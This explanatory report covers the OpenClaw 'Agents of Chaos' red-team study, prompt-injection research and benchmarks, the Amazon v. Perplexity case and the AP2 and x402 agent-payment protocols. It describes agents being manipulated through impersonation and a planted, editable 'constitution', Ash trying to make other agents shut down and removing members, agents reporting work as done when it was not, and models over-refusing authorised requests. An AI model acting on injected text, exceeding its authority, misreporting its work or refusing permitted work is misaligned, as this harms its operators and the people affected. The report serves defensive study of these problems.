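Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to it in its memory, but the researcher could edit the linked web page and later added "holidays" with their own rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because their names appeared in a table of banned members. It sent the link to Jarvis without being asked. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes how a tampered message can spread this way from one agent to others through shared channels, summaries and stored memory.

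Two failures used up the operator's resources. In the first, Shapira asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, and each began a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and the email server stopped working. Neither agent had warned its operator. In the second, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with comments and a further question. *Agents of Chaos* first reported that this exchange lasted at least nine days. A later web version, which links to the chat logs, says it lasted about an hour, after which the agents ended their own scheduled jobs.

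When someone asked Quinn about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, or about research on censorship in language models, its answers broke off with "An unknown error occurred", which looked to the user like an ordinary fault. The team attributes the errors to the service of Quinn's provider, Moonshot AI.

The last failure happened after the two weeks had ended. Shapira posed as Wendler again and told Ash about an invented emergency, making serious accusations against a named but fictional man. Ash emailed its contacts and tried to publish the story on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension blocked the post. Other members of the lab soon wrote to Shapira about the message. A real person accused this way would have had a complaint, but Shapira and colleagues leave open whether it should be against the impostor, the operator or one of the companies involved.

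### What the agents withstood

Five attempts failed, at least in part. Ash refused more than fourteen variations of hidden or disguised commands. Some were in an encoded string, some in a photograph of a noticeboard, and some between tags that marked them as having administrator rights. Ash also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after Shapira presented this as a test of skill and then as a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had given away Danny's bank details, refused to change them in the stored emails, although it had access to the files.

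In a fourth attempt, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real operator and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents correctly dismissed the email as manipulation. They then confirmed their judgement by asking the operator on Discord, but an impostor in control of that account would have given the same answer.

In the fifth, Shapira asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira did it. When the two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug recognised the request and warned Mira, and they agreed to be more careful with Shapira. On the study's website, Shapira and colleagues object to the paper's occasional description of these cases as failed experiments, because the agents mostly handled them correctly.

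The attempts that failed tended to look like attacks, with encoded text, fake tags or an urgent story about stolen passwords, while those that worked looked more like complaints, requests for a favour or office administration. Sixteen cases are too few to prove a rule, but experiments with larger samples suggest the same pattern.

### Agents that waited to be asked

The agents rarely used their timed wake-ups to carry out plans of their own, such as listing the steps for opening an email account and doing one every half hour. This was partly because scheduled jobs often failed to run during the first days. But Shapira and colleagues did not see the agents take more initiative after an upgrade partly fixed the scheduler. They compare getting an agent to act independently to ordinary programming with the instructions in English.

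Ash needed a lot of help to set up an email account. Giving it a working browser took considerable time, and it then failed to register for an account. After it searched for providers, the team settled on ProtonMail with it and helped it register. Ash then couldn't log in because the browser tool did not work with ProtonMail's pages. The team switched to command-line email programs and used the AI coding assistant Cursor to get past the prompts that Ash could not handle. The first email arrived the following day. Yet the paper also mentions an agent that set up an email service by itself, over several hours of trial and error.

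The agents were generally passive, with some odd exceptions. In Wired's *OpenClaw Agents Can Be Guilt-Tripped Into Self-Sabotage*, David Bau, who heads the lab, says he received urgent-sounding emails complaining that nobody was paying attention to the sender. According to the article, the agents had apparently found out from the web that he was in charge, and one talked about going to the press. Overall, the study is better evidence that people can talk agents into things than that agents pursue their own projects.

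### Why a shared channel is hard for an agent

A person in a busy group chat keeps track of who is who partly from memory and partly from cues outside the text, but a language model gets only a single sequence of text. That sequence includes the operator's instructions, strangers' messages and the bodies of emails, and a line stating that a message comes from Chris is just more text. Besides being fooled by impersonators, an agent can fail to recognize its own messages. Flux once mistook its earlier Discord messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code so that the two could compare.

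The framework could help by telling the model who is speaking and what that person may do. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SudoBench*, traced what OpenClaw and three related frameworks pass to the model. None of the four supplied a stable user ID or a list of the sender's permissions. OpenClaw does work out whether the sender is the owner, but uses the answer only to block certain tools. Its developers closed a report about this as "not planned". (Ash did manage to compare user IDs on Discord, so an agent can sometimes get hold of one.)

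Siu and colleagues then measured how much such information would help. They wrote 135 pairs of scenarios that differ only in the authority behind the request. In one pair, a memo asks for a client's contact list to be sent to a colleague. The memo comes either from a verified manager or from an outsider whose identity the company could not confirm. A model passes only if it sends the list for the manager and declines for the outsider, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero. The team tested ten models in April and May 2026.

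| What the model or software had | Both decisions right | Did both actions | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authority | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| The source of each document | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| The permissions that applied | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% |
| Source and permissions | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% |
| The same, with a perfect block on forbidden actions | 62.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

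With no information, the model cannot tell the two halves of a pair apart, so it can pass only by chance. The models refused 40% of unauthorised requests without labels and 86% with both kinds of label. Labels made almost no difference to authorised requests, and the models failed more than a third of those under every condition. The team examined 500 of these failures and found that in 22% the model had refused because the material was sensitive, regardless of the permissions. Jarvis reacted similarly to the words "Social Security number".

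The last row assumes software that stops every forbidden action before it happens. This is simple when the rule is about what a user may do, because the software can check a list. It is much harder when the user is allowed to send a file but the idea of sending it came from a stranger's memo, because the software has to trace which text led to the action.

OpenClaw's developers have a simpler answer, which is to keep strangers from messaging the agent. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports a single operator or a team whose members trust one another, and warns that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools. By that standard, the laboratory was running the program in an unsupported way, though Wired noted that nothing in the software prevented this. The advice also addresses only part of the problem, because an agent with one trusted operator still reads what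 strangers write if it has an email inbox.

### Whether anyone can fully solve prompt injection

Ash's constitution is an example of prompt injection, like the emails that planted false memories in OpenClaw agents. Shapira and colleagues regard the weakness as structural, because instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text, so it has no reliable way to tell them apart.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even building models that can tell would not be enough. They call their argument informal, and it runs roughly as follows.

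1. A useful agent must sometimes act on what other people write. If an email states that the head of department has approved a travel refund, and this is true, the agent should take it into account.
2. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context: who is asking, who will receive the result, whose information is involved, what kind of information or action it is, and on what authority.
3. An attacker can make a false claim about any of these, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the claim were true.
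4. When it has to decide, the agent often lacks the evidence to tell a true claim from a false one.
5. A fixed rule that accepts such claims therefore lets attacks through, and one that rejects them blocks honest requests.

An attacker may also try to sway the agent's judgement without changing the facts of the request, for example by warning that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today.

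The argument is sound, but it shows only that no fixed rule can be perfect. It doesn't show how often a good system would fail. The fourth premise also depends on the setting. If the agent can look up the refund in the department's own records, the false claim no longer works. Human assistants receive forged invoices too, and companies guard against them by asking for a second signature on large payments. This takes time and a person's attention, which people use agents to save.

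Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two common defences against emails containing false claims of authority in ordinary business language. The first is a separate program that scans incoming text for injected commands. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, two versions of Meta's detector scored 0.43 and 0.59. The second is to train the model itself to resist injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, a Llama model without this training wrongly sent an email in 54.0% of cases, and a version with it did so in 88.2%. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 cruder attacks from an earlier public contest. The test covered only one 70-billion-parameter model and one kind of training, so the result may not apply to the leading companies' models.

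A third approach puts the limits outside the model. CaMeL, a 2025 system, keeps untrusted text away from the agent's plan and restricts how each piece of data may be used. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that strict isolation would also make an agent ignore a genuine approval. OpenClaw's developers advise operators to assume that someone will manipulate the model, and to decide beforehand who can reach it and what it can access. Neither measure requires the model to recognise an attack, and I expect such limits to do more for an unattended agent than further training against suspicious phrases.

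Measured attack success rates range from under 1% to nearly 100%, mostly because the studies give attackers different opportunities. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. The attackers could see the whole conversation, but they also had to hide what they had done. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, 19.6% of attacked runs ended with the agent compromised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant that fixed attacks had fooled in fewer than 1% of cases. When they had an automated attacker revise its emails to fit the agent's situation, it succeeded 96.7% of the time.

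Newer models are not reliably safer. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, against the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, and against the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. The competition's organisers found that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. Even the lowest rates are a concern for an agent that reads email all day, because an attacker can keep sending messages until one works.

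### Fundamental and contingent failures

Shapira and colleagues call a failure contingent if better engineering would probably fix it, and fundamental if it may require a different kind of system. Ash's missing delete command and the unreliable scheduler easily count as contingent. The researchers classify two problems as fundamental: the mixing of instructions with data, and an agent's poor grasp of who can see what it writes. Engineers could give Ash a private workspace, but Ash might still post in the wrong channel. Shapira and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two categories is not clean.

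On the website, Shapira and colleagues draw the distinction somewhat differently, between failures that would disappear with a more capable model and failures that are architectural. Their example of an architectural failure is an agent that trusts a document from an address someone else controls, which they believe no amount of capability will prevent. That seems too strong, since a framework could save a fixed copy of the constitution when the operator approves it, or treat anything fetched later as untrusted. OpenClaw now does some of the latter by labeling where memories came from.

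Later tests suggest that the failures over authority depended more on the agents' setup than it seemed in February. They arose partly because nobody had told the model who was speaking, and Siu and colleagues got much better refusals by adding a few lines of text as labels. With both kinds of label, Kimi K2.6, the successor to the model behind Ash, refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests. It also completed at most 61% of authorised ones, so its operator would have had a safer but often less useful agent. False labels inside a document fooled the models in only 25 of 300 runs, and six of the ten models were never fooled.

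The frameworks have been slower to change. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (April 2026) found that attacks at some stages succeeded 50% to 100% of the time for most combinations tested. The audit in *SudoBench*, published in November, still found no framework that passed the sender's permissions to the model.

These tests are also narrower than what happened on Discord. Each scenario in *SudoBench* contains one request and lasts at most five rounds, and the ten models include none from the GPT-6 or Claude Fable families. Jannali pressured Ash from midnight until after nine in the morning, and relied on an apology. A benchmark of single requests cannot show whether a newer model would resist such prolonged pressure.

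## Amazon v. Perplexity: an agent inside a customer's account

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over whether Amazon has to allow AI agents to shop through customers' own accounts. For example, a customer asks for printer paper, and the agent buys it. The agent's instructions usually come from someone entitled to give them, unlike those that got Ash into trouble on Discord.

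In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a browser that runs on the customer's computer, much like Google Chrome, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to Judge Milan Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the Assistant shops by taking screenshots of the browser and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for moving around Amazon's site. Because the customer has already logged in, the Assistant can use the customer's account and reach pages that require a password.

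### Amazon's objections

In November 2024, Perplexity's earlier "Buy with Pro" service placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist* by Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025). This broke the terms of Amazon's Prime membership and could make it hard for customers to return goods. Kaba writes that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached a deal.

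Comet used customers' accounts instead. Amazon noticed the Assistant in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself. When Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked it, and Kaba says a new version of Comet got around the block within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself.

Amazon mainly demanded that the Assistant stop identifying itself as Chrome, since Amazon cannot monitor or restrict an agent it cannot recognise. Kaba also complained that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery method, and that it did not offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. He also raised security concerns, citing press reports that Comet had followed a phishing email to a malicious website and then asked its user for bank login details.

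Perplexity replied in a blog post that Amazon's use of legal threats to block innovation was "bullying" (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing shoppers ads (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amazon has a commercial interest in the dispute because it launched its own shopping agents in 2025. Its security worries also have some basis, since the experiments on OpenClaw's memory and on Ash show how easily outside text can steer an agent.

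### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation and obtained information, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the Assistant out of the store while the case continued.

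Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted the injunction in March 2026, after first indicating that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". She also thought the order would hurt Perplexity less than the Assistant's visits hurt Amazon, because people could still use Comet on other websites, as Courthouse News reported. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold until the appeal is decided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

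On 4 August a panel of three judges threw out the injunction. Smith, who wrote the opinion, decided that Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. He did not rule on whether any access was authorised.

The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so Smith treated it as a tool and asked whether Perplexity had used it to get into Amazon's servers. He relied on the technical description in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which supports Perplexity. When a customer opens a product page, the browser on their computer contacts Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive information from that browser and send back instructions, but they never contact Amazon directly. Smith concluded that it was the customer who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's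 help.

Smith was also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity had violated the CFAA, its customers might be guilty of helping, and he doubted that Congress meant to make criminals out of people who use a shopping agent.

The ruling depends heavily on where the browser runs. Some companies run the agent's browser in their own data centres, so their machines contact the shop directly. Smith left open whether a company with more control over its agent might have gained entry, and he limited the decision to this technology and this law. Courts could therefore treat two products differently even if they look the same to the customer.

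Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. It argued that website owners must be able to set the terms on which "potentially destructive" agents enter secure systems, according to MLex (2026), and that the panel had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. The court denied the request on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

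The opinion said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon took this approach on 21 September, filing an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with data from its own servers. This accusation could be important because Smith allowed for a different result on different facts. After the filing, the case was back in the district court with no injunction in force, and neither court had ruled on the contract claims.

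Amazon had meanwhile blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. From 20 September, customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. The appeals ruling did not stop Amazon from blocking Muse, because it denied Amazon a court order against Perplexity but gave no agent a right to access the store.

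### May a customer lend an account to an agent?

The case for letting the Assistant in comes down to a short argument:

1. A customer may use their own account.
2. A customer may have someone or something else do whatever they may do there themselves.
3. The Assistant does what the customer asks, on the customer's behalf.
4. So the Assistant may use the account.

Customers may use their own accounts, but their permission comes from Amazon's Conditions of Use, which include terms for agents. Amazon can argue that it never allowed customers to shop by any means they choose. Few customers read these conditions, and breaking them is very different from hacking. But the conditions are part of the account agreement, so the contract claim looks stronger than the claim Amazon lost.

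Delegation is a harder question because some permissions are personal. People often let others shop for them, as when a daughter orders groceries through her father's account. But a gym member usually can't send a friend in their place, and the gym makes that rule.

Amazon wanted the panel to apply *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a site that combined people's contacts from several social networks, and with its users' consent it had promotional messages sent to their Facebook friends. Facebook told Power by letter to stop, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even when users have shared their credentials, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The judges gave the example of someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and carries a shotgun into the bank. The bank can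 ban him even though the key is valid and the friend consents.

The August ruling left that decision in place. Smith noted that the court in 2016 had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether the access was authorised. So if a company does access a service's computers, the customer's consent protects the company only until the service objects.

Amazon wants to bar AI agents as a class, although most of their visits consist of ordinary clicks. A bank that bars a man with a shotgun, by contrast, is responding to something dangerous he is doing. Amazon's best argument is that an agent may obey instructions in the text of a product page, which a person using the customer's account would not. But the evidence it gave the appeals court was thin, because only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. A broad right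 to exclude software could also affect people nobody wants to exclude, such as a blind customer who uses a screen reader to help operate the page.

The lawyers spent much of the appeal arguing over whom the Assistant acts for. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's browser, Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at the checkout without anyone saying that Apple has entered the store. But Safari fills in a form that the customer has opened, whereas the Assistant picks the product, following instructions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon quoted Perplexity's own description of an agent that "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

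Perplexity has also made the human comparison, likening an agent in its blog post to an employee whom the customer hires. This supports its claim about delegation, since people do send assistants to the shops. But the comparison is awkward in court, because a human assistant is a separate visitor whom the shop can turn away, and this one takes directions from Perplexity. On the question of who accessed the account, the company needs the Assistant to resemble a browser instead.

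Amazon's complaint described an intruder who used code "rather than a lockpick", according to the extract in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025). This description omits the customer, who gave the agent access. Amazon made a better comparison in September, when its spokesperson likened shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That comparison acknowledges that the diner wants the delivery but still gives the restaurant a say. A diner can send a neighbour to collect dinner without asking anyone, but Perplexity offers this service to the public under its own terms, so it seems closer to the delivery app.

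### Why Amazon's records cannot show who acted

When a browser requests a page, the shop's server receives the computer's network address, the browser's name, and a cookie, a small piece of text that ties the request to a logged-in session. With Comet, the address and cookie are the customer's. If Comet also identifies itself as Chrome, as Amazon alleges, nothing in the request shows that an agent sent it. A click on "Add to basket" sends the same data whether a person or a model makes it.

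The log therefore records that someone using a certain customer's session bought printer paper at 14:02. Amazon can look for further clues, such as very regular pauses between clicks, and it did detect Comet in August 2025. These clues only suggest how likely it is that an agent is involved, and the software's maker can change them in the next version.

This makes it hard to work out what happened when a customer disputes an order. Suppose a customer says she never ordered twelve boxes of paper. She may have forgotten ordering them, the agent may have misread "12" in her request or followed an instruction that a seller hid in a product description, or a thief may have her password. Amazon's log could look the same in all these cases. Perplexity's servers handled the screenshots and instructions that might show what happened, but those records belong to Perplexity.

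"Buy with Pro" orders, by contrast, came from accounts that Perplexity controlled, so Amazon could tell which company was buying but had no direct relationship with the person who wanted the goods.

### Declared names and signed requests

The simplest remedy is for the agent to identify itself. Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a line of text that states which program is requesting the page. An agent's maker can put the agent's name in that string, and the website can then allow, limit or refuse it. Smith describes Perplexity's decision not to do this as the centre of the dispute. The string is easy to add, but it doesn't prove identity because any program can send any text. Identifying an agent honestly can also lead websites to refuse it. Tenner, an agent that holds its own wallet, identifies itself and has still been refused access.

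Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), makes the name hard to fake. It applies a general method for signing web requests that the IETF published in 2024, and it works like this:

1. The agent's maker creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a set address on its own website.
2. When the agent asks for a page, its software uses the private key to sign part of the request, including the name of the site it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires.
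3. The agent sends the signature along with the request, and says where to find the public key.
4. The website, or a security company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature.
5. If the check succeeds, the website knows which maker's key signed the request and applies whatever rule it has for that maker.

The signature covers the site's name and soon expires, so a copied one can't be used on another site or for long. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests this way. Cloudflare and Akamai, which filter traffic for a large share of the web, can check such signatures, and Visa built its scheme for shopping agents on the same method. Amazon already sells a version of what it demanded from Perplexity, since its cloud division offers signing to customers who run agents in its hosted browser.

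Signing requests suits agents that run in a data centre, where the private key stays on the company's machines, but Comet runs on the customer's computer. If every copy carried the same key, someone would soon extract it, so Perplexity would have to sign requests on its servers or give each copy its own key.

A valid signature identifies the company behind the agent, but it does not show that the customer asked for the purchase or that the agent is following the customer's instructions rather than planted ones. A missing signature doesn't prove that a person is present either, since an agent can leave it out to pass as human.

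### Credentials that name the person and the agent

Delegated credentials deal with the customer's side. Many people have used one already, when they let a calendar app read their Google account without giving it their password. The usual standard is OAuth. If a shop offered it to shopping agents, the steps would be these:

1. The agent sends the customer to the shop's own login page, so the agent never handles the password.
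2. The shop shows the customer what the agent is asking to do, for example to search and to place orders.
3. If the customer agrees, the shop issues a token, a string of data that works for a limited time and only for those actions.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the shop refuses anything the token does not cover.
5. The customer or the shop can cancel the token without touching the password.

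A 2020 extension to OAuth lets a token identify both a person and the party acting for them. A 2023 extension allows more specific limits than a general permission to "place orders". A token could then permit the Assistant to spend up to $50 of this customer's money on stationery before Friday. The log entry for the printer paper would include both names, and the shop could reject the twelve boxes if they exceeded the limit. Payment protocols such as AP2 use signed permissions for the purchase itself.

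| Arrangement | Names the customer | Names the agent or its maker | Limits what the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's company uses its own account ("Buy with Pro") | No | Yes, as account holder | No |
| Agent borrows the customer's login (Comet) | Yes | No | No |
| Borrowed login with a declared name | Yes | Yes, but anyone can copy the name | Only if the shop has rules for that name |
| Borrowed login with signed requests | Yes | Yes | Only if the shop has rules for that maker |
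| Delegated credential | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OAuth is common in services that have an interface for other programs, and the Model Context Protocol uses it to control access to remote tools. Tokens that name both the customer and the agent and set a spending limit are much less common. Most shops don't offer them, so an agent has to use the customer's login and the visible page.

Even a good token does not check the agent's judgement. If the token allows up to $50 of stationery, a purchase prompted by a hidden instruction would still go through within that limit, and the log would correctly show that the customer had authorised the agent to buy. The token also gives little protection to a customer who approves a broad permission to save time.

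Tokens would not have ended this lawsuit either. The shop issues them, so Amazon could decline to give Perplexity one, just as it could refuse a declared or signed agent. The technology would give both companies a reliable record of who did what, but a court or legislature still has to decide to what extent a shop may refuse an agent that a customer has chosen.

### The NIST initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with different services, and research on agent security and identity.

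In January, before the announcement, NIST asked the public for information about threats to agents, including prompt injection, and about ways to limit and monitor what agents do. In early February, it published a concept paper proposing a practical demonstration of how existing identity standards, such as OAuth, could apply to agents. In the paper, NIST asked how an organisation should identify an agent, prove that the agent is acting for a certain person, restrict its access, and keep records that tie its actions to a human. NIST also planned meetings with companies about what keeps them from adopting agents. None of these early documents sets a standard that a shop or an agent's maker could adopt.

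The concept paper deals mainly with agents inside an organisation, such as one that helps employees with office work or writes software. The employer controls the agent, the accounts and the systems the agent enters, so it can require them all to use the same kind of token. Amazon and Perplexity are separate companies, and they disagree about whether the agent should be in the store at all. A standard could give them a common format for the agent's name and the customer's permission, but Amazon would still have to agree to accept both.

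## AP2 and x402: how an agent pays

Even when a shop allows agents, they need a way to pay. Card and bank payments assume that an identified person holds the account and proves it with a password or a code. They also assume that this person has seen the total, deliberately pressed "buy", and can dispute the charge if something goes wrong.

An agent weakens each of these assumptions. If it uses a customer's saved card, the bank can identify the customer but can't tell who chose the goods. The customer may have given a general instruction weeks earlier and never seen the basket. She can still dispute the charge, but she may not know what the agent agreed to. If the agent has its own wallet, there may be nobody who would notice a bad payment.

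Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) keeps signed records of what the customer allowed, as evidence of intent. More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, backed its launch in September 2025, according to *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* on the payments news site PYMNTS. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. Another protocol, x402, lets a program pay during a web request without an account at the shop.

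### Signed permissions in AP2

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The customer will be away when that happens, so her permission has to be exact enough for software to check later.

AP2's designers call a signed permission a mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each is "open" while it only lists conditions, and "closed" once it refers to one particular basket. The purchase then runs as follows:

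1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the customer wants and drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable product codes, the quantity and the permitted shops. The payment mandate sets the highest price, here $99.99.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows her the drafts. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them with her key. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
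3. She leaves. When the price falls to $95, the agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the item, the price and the terms of sale.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both contain a fingerprint of the shop's record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record.
5. The credential provider, for example the company behind her digital wallet, checks the $95 against her limit and releases a payment token for this purchase.
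6. The shop checks the basket against the permitted items. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket, and then charges the card.
7. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

If the customer is present at checkout, she approves the finished basket and signs the closed mandates herself. In a simpler version, the agent's provider signs for her after she consents, and the shop has to trust that provider.

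AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code outside the model has to perform all the checks, so that a manipulated agent cannot override the limits. A hidden instruction might still lead the agent to choose the worse of two permitted pairs, but it could not make the agent buy a $400 coat if the shop and credential provider are honest.

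The protection against repeat purchases is weaker. An agent must not reuse an open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Credential providers and card networks may reject duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Preventing repeat purchases therefore depends partly on the agent, which the designers don't trust. They suggest having ordinary code hold the agent's key and inspect each mandate before signing it.

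AP2 also works best for exact requests. Its standard conditions use product codes, so "comfortable running shoes" is hard to express. A shop that is unsure can ask the customer to confirm. The designers recommend that mandates expire as soon as the task allows. Their sample mandates last an hour, but an agent waiting for a price to drop could need one that lasts weeks.

Even a simple spending limit can be ambiguous. The documentation defines the limit in cents, but one of its examples writes it as "100.50". If one program reads this number as cents and another reads it as whole units of the currency, their limits will differ by a factor of 100.

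### A price and a signature in x402

Web servers answer every request with a numbered code, such as 404 for a missing page. Code 402, "Payment Required", was almost unused until x402 appeared in May 2025. Polygon, a blockchain network that supports x402, describes an exchange along these lines:

1. The agent's software asks a server for something that costs money.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and the payment methods it accepts.
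3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation for that amount, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server checks the signature, either itself or through a facilitator, a company that handles x402 payments for sellers.
5. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain.
6. The server sends what the agent asked for, with a receipt.

Buyers usually pay in USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar, though Coinbase, which developed x402, notes that sellers can accept others. They need no card and no account with the seller. This suits purchases too small for a normal card fee, such as a database lookup for a tenth of a cent.

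The signed authorisation names the payer's wallet, the recipient's wallet and the amount. It also contains a one-time number that prevents reuse and a time window, which lasts 65 seconds in a sample from Avalanche, another blockchain network. According to x402's *Exact Scheme*, the facilitator can send the money only to the address the server gave. Someone who copies the authorisation therefore gains very little, whereas a stolen card number may work until the bank cancels it.

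To sell the shoes this way, the shop would answer the agent's order with a price of $95 and return an order confirmation after payment. The authorisation has no field for the shoes or for the customer's $100 limit. Any limit has to be in the wallet's software, and any description of the goods has to be in the shop's or agent's records.

A purchase can use both protocols. AP2's documentation includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while the customer is absent. Mandates record what she allowed, and the money moves in USDC.

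### When the wrong pair arrives

Suppose the customer opens the box and finds the wrong shoes. What she can prove depends on where the mistake happened.

| What went wrong | Evidence with AP2 and a card | Evidence with x402 alone |
|---|---|---|
| The shop packed a different pair from the one in the basket | The shop's signed record names the pair it sold | The blockchain shows $95 going to the shop's wallet, but not what for |
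| The agent ordered a pair she had not permitted | Her open mandate conflicts with the closed one, and the shop should have refused the order | No signed record of what she permitted |
| The agent drafted the wrong product code and she approved it | Her own signature covers the wrong pair | No signed record of what she asked for |

In the first case, AP2 spares her an argument about what she ordered, but the signatures don't show what was in the box, so she still needs a photograph or a returned parcel. In the second, the mandates point to a failed check at the shop. That is much better than having only the agent's account, because agents can report a task as done when it isn't, as the experiment with Ash showed.

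The third case is the hardest because the records are all valid but the customer still has the wrong shoes. In a sample mandate from the documentation, the readable title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" and the size appears only in the product code, so a customer who checks just the title could approve a pair that doesn't fit. Her earlier conversation with the agent might show what she asked for, but it isn't part of the mandates.

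*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's technical specification, explains how to verify the mandates and receipts in a dispute, but doesn't define the dispute process itself. In practice, whether she gets a refund, and from whom, depends on the card network's rules, the shop's returns policy and the law.

### Cards, accounts and wallets

How an agent gets its money matters as much as the protocol. The simplest arrangement is to let it use the customer's own card. A virtual card, which is a separate card number linked to the same funds, is safer because the issuer can restrict it to a set amount or a single shop. Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, pays with a company card.

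In September 2026 the payments company Ant International introduced a business account for agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant verifies which agent is using the account and monitors its activity in real time, and that the business can intervene. Ant promises to cover all losses if a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction. Ant says no other payments firm offers this.

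Finally, an agent can control a cryptocurrency wallet itself, as Tenner does. Anyone with the wallet's secret key can spend what is in it.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a payment | Who can reverse it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed card | The cardholder, by freezing the card, or the issuer | The shop, or the issuer after a dispute | The shop if it sent the wrong goods; often the cardholder if the agent made the mistake |
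| Capped virtual card | As above, and the issuer declines anything over the cap | As above | As above, but only up to the cap |
| Ant's account for agents | The business or Ant | The recipient; Ant promises compensation instead | Ant, for the errors it covers; otherwise probably the business |
| Wallet the agent controls | Whoever controls the wallet software or key, before the agent signs | Only the recipient, by sending the money back | Whoever put the money in |

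The issuer of USDC can freeze a wallet, but it offers no equivalent of a card dispute, so the best way to protect an agent's wallet is to keep little money in it.

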